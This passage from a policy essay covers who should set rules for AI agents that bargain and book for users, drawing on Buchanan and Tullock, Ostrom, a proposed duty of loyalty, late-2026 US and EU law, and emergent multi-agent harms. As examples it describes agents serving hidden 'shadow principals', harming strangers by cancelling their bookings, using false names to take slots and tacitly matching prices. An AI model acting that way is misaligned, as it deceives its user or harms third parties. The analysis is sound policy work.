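In practice this regress ends quickly, because either the clinic announces a rule or nobody agrees and the old rule stays. The result then depends on who controls the slots or which rule happened to come first, and bargaining hasn't justified it. Something similar could happen on a much larger scale, since Tomašev and colleagues think a vast economy of agents is on course to emerge without anyone designing it.

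James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock suggested a better way to end the regress in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). People who disagree about one decision may still agree on a general rule for many decisions, because they don't know which side they will be on each time. Suppose the clinic's rule will last for years, and each of the three expects to be in Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's positions equally often. Each can then expect the average in the last column, so all three prefer "highest value first". They don't need another rule to settle a unanimous choice. (This assumes that people honestly report what a slot is worth to them.)

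Buchanan and Tullock also considered how many people should have to agree to each later decision. Requiring more agreement protects people from decisions that harm them, but it makes decisions harder to reach. For a building with 100 residents, suppose the two costs add up like this, where *k* is the number of residents who must agree:

total cost = (100 − *k*) + *k*²/100

The first part is the harm from decisions that go through over someone's objection, and the second is the cost of reaching agreement. The total is lowest when *k* is 50. If agents halve the cost of reaching agreement, the total is lowest when *k* is 100, which gives every resident a veto. Lower bargaining costs are therefore a reason to require more consent, although any resident with a veto could still hold out for more money.

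### When people already know which side they will be on

The constitutional reply works only while people are uncertain which side of a rule they will be on. If a slot is worth $40 to Chloe because that's all she can spare, she will probably lose out every month under "highest value first". Landlords and restaurants can usually tell which rules would favor them, because few landlords expect to become tenants and restaurants don't become diners.

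Personal agents could make this worse by removing the uncertainty. Suppose Chloe's agent uses her diary and income to predict how often she will be the person with the least at stake, and the rest of the time she is equally likely to be in either of the other two positions. If the prediction is more than about 48% of the time, she does better with the lottery, and a loyal agent will tell her so. Three agents with good forecasts may disagree as much about a rule for the next five years as about tonight's slots.

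Unanimity also gives a veto to anyone who likes the present arrangement. People with the fastest agents could block any move away from first come, first served. And the agreement covers only those who took part in it, which leaves out the routine patient who never called the clinic and lost an appointment to someone who did.

A designer can preserve some of the uncertainty by choosing rules early, before agents have much history to forecast from, and by making each rule cover many kinds of cases. Where positions are fixed, people will have to settle on the rule some other way, and who runs that process matters a great deal.

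### Five possible rule-makers

| Rule-maker | Why people might accept its rules | Conflict of interest | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform where agents meet | People choose to use it, and it knows what it has to share out | It earns money from sales and may run an agent of its own | Almost anything on its own site, such as cancelling orders or closing accounts |
| The AI company | Users choose its agents, though the people those agents deal with don't | It wants its customers to do well, and may have customers on both sides | The behaviour of its own models, but not of anyone else's |
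| A standards body | Technical expertise and, in some cases, open meetings | Its members sell agents, payments or goods | Only what companies choose to adopt |
| The users of the resource | They live with the results | They may shut out newcomers | Fines and exclusion, if they control the resource |
| The state | Elections and courts | Lobbying, and disputes in which the state is a party | Fines, damages and bans within its borders |

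Platforms have the most direct control, but they may not be able to keep agents out. Amazon had won a court order that stopped an agent made by Perplexity, an AI search company, from shopping on Amazon's site for users. In August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the order. The court thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the agent had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the user is the one who accesses the site. The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). In September the court left its ruling in place, according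 to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Rijo concludes that no statute lets retailers bar this kind of traffic. That may go too far, since the ruling came from one appeals court and concerned a temporary order. The ruling also probably leaves a platform free to ration scarce goods by rules that apply to every customer, such as a limit of two tickets each.

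There are good reasons not to leave everything to platforms. According to *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford HAI policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), Amazon has its own shopping agent and doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives. If Amazon could also decide which rival agents may shop on its site, it would be setting the rules for its own competitors.

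Chaffer, in *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, sees the dispute as being about whether authority over agents comes from platforms' private rules or from open protocols. But someone has to write the protocols too. A 40-member industry body governs the standard that agents use to spend money, while the US government has issued no rules of its own, according to International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026). Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that what a standard permits by default becomes agents' usual behaviour. For example, checks on an agent's authorisation are still optional in MCP, so some developers leave them out.

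An AI company can make every copy of its model refuse to lie about a gearbox, which no platform or standards body can do. But if Ana's and Ben's agents run on the same model, the company sets limits for both sides of the sale. Neither Ana nor Ben had any say in those limits, and they would have trouble appealing them. On 29 September 2026, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) objects that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties.

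### Rules written by the users

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that people who share a resource can often govern it themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described fishers in Alanya, on the Turkish coast, who had fought over the best fishing sites. They listed the sites and drew lots for them each September. Every day until January, each boat moved one site to the east, and after that one site to the west, so everyone got a turn at the best sites. The rule was easy to enforce because anyone who took the wrong site would meet the person whose turn it was.

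Ostrom compared arrangements that lasted with ones that failed and found eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to meet. Nadia, Viktor, Omar and Rosa, who share the overnight computing budget, could meet them as follows.

| Ostrom's condition | For the overnight budget |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource and what it includes | Four named researchers share 100 million tokens, and nobody gets a second share by opening another account |
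| Rules that fit local conditions | Nobody gets a share too small to finish a job |
| Users can take part in changing the rules | The four review the order of priority every month |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Everyone can see who started or cancelled each job |
| Penalties that start small and grow | A warning comes first, then a night without access |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | A colleague with no job that night decides within an hour |
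| Outside authorities respect the users' right to make rules | Their employer doesn't overrule the rota |
| Several layers of rules for large systems | The team's rota fits inside a budget for the whole company |

Agents make some of these conditions easier to meet, because they can check a log every minute and attend every discussion of the rules. But the conditions suit people who know each other and expect to keep sharing. Thousands of strangers who want tables at the same restaurant aren't a clearly defined group and may never compete with each other again, so they can't easily run a rota.

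Users also need somebody to carry out their decisions. *Constitutional agents for online governance*, by Schneider, describes Social.coop, a social media server that its members govern democratically. Its technical team is supposed to implement what the members decide, but sometimes does so very slowly or not at all. One remedy is software that holds the administrator's powers and applies the members' rules automatically. Schneider supports cooperatives but thinks most online communities will never become cooperatives.

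### A duty of loyalty

No matter who writes the shared rules, each agent also has a provider whose interests may differ from its user's. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term *shadow principals* for the developers, platforms and advertisers that an agent may serve without its user's knowledge. For example, an agent booking a trip could choose a hotel that pays the agent's provider a commission and never mention a cheaper, better one.

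Telling users about the commission would help, but they still wouldn't see the hotels the agent rejected. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want the law to impose a four-part *duty of loyalty* on companies that develop agents and offer them to consumers, starting in fields such as finance and healthcare.

1. Companies must disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent.
2. They must not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
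3. They may use the data an agent collects only to carry out its user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
4. They must get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions.

The duty has to fall on companies because software isn't a legal person and has no money to pay damages. Courts probably wouldn't create this duty on their own, since under the common law a principal must directly control the agent's actions, and a user of an AI agent often doesn't. Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to pass a statute that creates the duty and limits it to what the company's agent does for a user. Their model is the 1974 American pension law, which treats people as trustees only to the extent that they perform certain functions.

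They don't think users' lawsuits alone could enforce the duty. If an agent makes 100,000 bookings that each cost $30 too much, users lose $3 million in total. But few of them will find out, and nobody will go to court over $30. A regulator would have to look for the pattern.

This duty would protect Ana from her agent's provider, but not from Ben's agent. The agent that cancelled a stranger's place at the gym had no hidden commission, steered nobody towards a product and sold no data, so it could meet the first three requirements. The fourth would only have made it ask its user, who might have said yes. Ben's agent also gave him the loyalty it owed him when it got the desk for $52 instead of $60.

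A badly written duty could even make things worse for other people. If the law requires a provider to act in Ana's best interests, the provider may worry that she can sue if its agent's admission that the gearbox is worn costs her $2,000. Lawyers avoid this problem because their duty to a client doesn't include lying for that client. A statute on agents would need a similar limit, along with rules on how agents treat the other side.

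### The law in late 2026

Under the American E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract can be valid even if software made it without a human, provided that the software's actions are legally attributable to the person it binds. Anthropic's conclusion from Project Deal that legal frameworks for models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet", quoted by Legal IT Insider, is therefore too strong for contracts. The hard part is deciding when an agent's actions are attributable to its user. One agent in Project Deal bought its user a snowboard that the user already owned. The user had authorised the agent to shop, but would probably not have authorised that purchase.

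The most detailed American proposal is the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July 2026. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee and isn't law. The bill would require large platforms to admit agents that users authorise, on the same terms as the users themselves, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and accept duties, much like those in the Stanford brief, that users couldn't sign away.

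The bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who pays when an agent goes beyond its instructions because of an error or a seller's manipulation. A user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" might get one far more expensive than expected, and the user, hotel, booking site and provider could all deny responsibility.

The rules on complaints matter most to people outside the deal. The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, the June discussion draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), would let users, large platforms and agents complain to the FTC. The stranger at the gym might count as a user of some platform, but would struggle to name a duty the agent had broken, because nearly all the agent's duties protect its own user. The most likely one is a duty to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and a court would have to decide whether this covers strangers. The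 draft also applies only to platforms with more than 50 million American customers, so it would not cover a gym or clinic that runs its own booking system.

The draft could reduce crowding between agents by letting platforms limit how many requests an agent makes and charge for the excess, but only in proportion to the platforms' own costs and risks. If nineteen extra requests cost a platform one cent and made Ben wait 15 minutes longer, the fee would be based on the one cent, without counting Ben's wait.

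Identification is another gap. An agent usually logs in with its user's password, so a bank or shop can't tell the two apart or see what the user authorised. Genasci Smith and colleagues want the other side to be able to check who the user is, which company runs the agent and what the agent may do. The draft would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology to find or write standards for this, but wouldn't make providers adopt them. The Stanford brief suggests that adopting them be a condition of registration.

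Other American proposals are less developed. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing on 30 September that technology companies should be liable for attacks by their agents, and that he planned a bill. In October Michael Selig, the chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked who is accountable when software trades cryptocurrency for its user. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) gives his example of a refrigerator that invests its owner's money. The agency is still asking the industry for suggestions.

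The European Union's revised product liability directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It makes companies liable for defective software and protects bystanders as well as users. But it covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, so it won't help someone who only lost an appointment or got a bad price.

### Dividing the powers

Most of these laws and proposals depend on finding a provider, platform or user who did something wrong. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, argues that many agents can produce a harmful result even when each acts within its authority. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote that someone who authorises a representative is the author of what the representative does. In this sense Ana is the author of her agent's bargain, but a million such bargains together produce a going price that nobody authorised.

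Baronchelli cites evidence from an experiment and from a real market. In the experiment, Baronchelli and colleagues rewarded language-model agents for choosing the same name as their partner. The group could develop a strong preference for one name even though no agent showed that preference by itself, so an inspector who tested each agent separately would have missed it. In the market case, from 2011, two booksellers' programs set prices for a biology textbook on Amazon. One charged slightly less than its rival and the other about 27% more than its rival, so the price rose by about 27% each round. At that rate, a $100 book would pass $23 million after 52 rounds. The textbook's price reached $23.7 million.

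Hobbes wanted a single sovereign to prevent disorder. Baronchelli thinks we are more likely to get several sovereigns, each a platform that governs its own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. A better arrangement would divide powers among institutions, as financial markets do. In the United States, stock exchanges run the trading and a public regulator reviews their rules. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped to crash American share prices for a few minutes. The exchanges and the brokers' own regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, without requiring investors to prove whose program had caused the crash.

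Tech Policy Press' *Governing AI Agents with Democratic Algorithmic Institutions* describes AI governance as a patchwork with no defined centre. In such a patchwork, having many institutions isn't enough, because each can say that a complaint belongs to another. Baronchelli's test is whether someone harmed by an outcome many agents produced can reach an authority with the power to put it right. The same test is useful for the gym and bike examples below, though they involve fewer agents.

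| Outcome | Who could put it right | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| An agent cancels a stranger's place at the gym | The gym | The stranger may never learn why the place disappeared |
| Sellers' agents match each other's prices at $16 | A competition authority | The sellers may have made no agreement that it can prove |
| A bike sells for $38 instead of $65 because the seller has a weaker agent | The agent's provider | The seller never sees the higher price |
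| A deal between Ana and a delivery company sends fumes into Chloe's street | The city council | Nobody has broken a rule |
| Thousands of applications from agents bury a good one | Possibly nobody | Employers act separately, and the applicant can't tell what happened |

To pass the test, an authority needs records from every agent involved as well as a complaints form. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that some failures between agents are beyond any single organisation's controls. The authority must also be able to act without finding a culprit, as the exchanges did. And it needs a rule to apply, because giving the stranger's place back may mean taking it from someone else who booked in good faith.

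At the clinic, patients' representatives could choose the booking rule, the clinic could run it, and an outside ombudsman could hear complaints. If an agent had used false names to take Chloe's slot, the ombudsman could demand the records and give her the next slot. But the ombudsman shouldn't be able to replace the rule, or people who lost the argument over it would send their agents to the ombudsman to reopen that argument.
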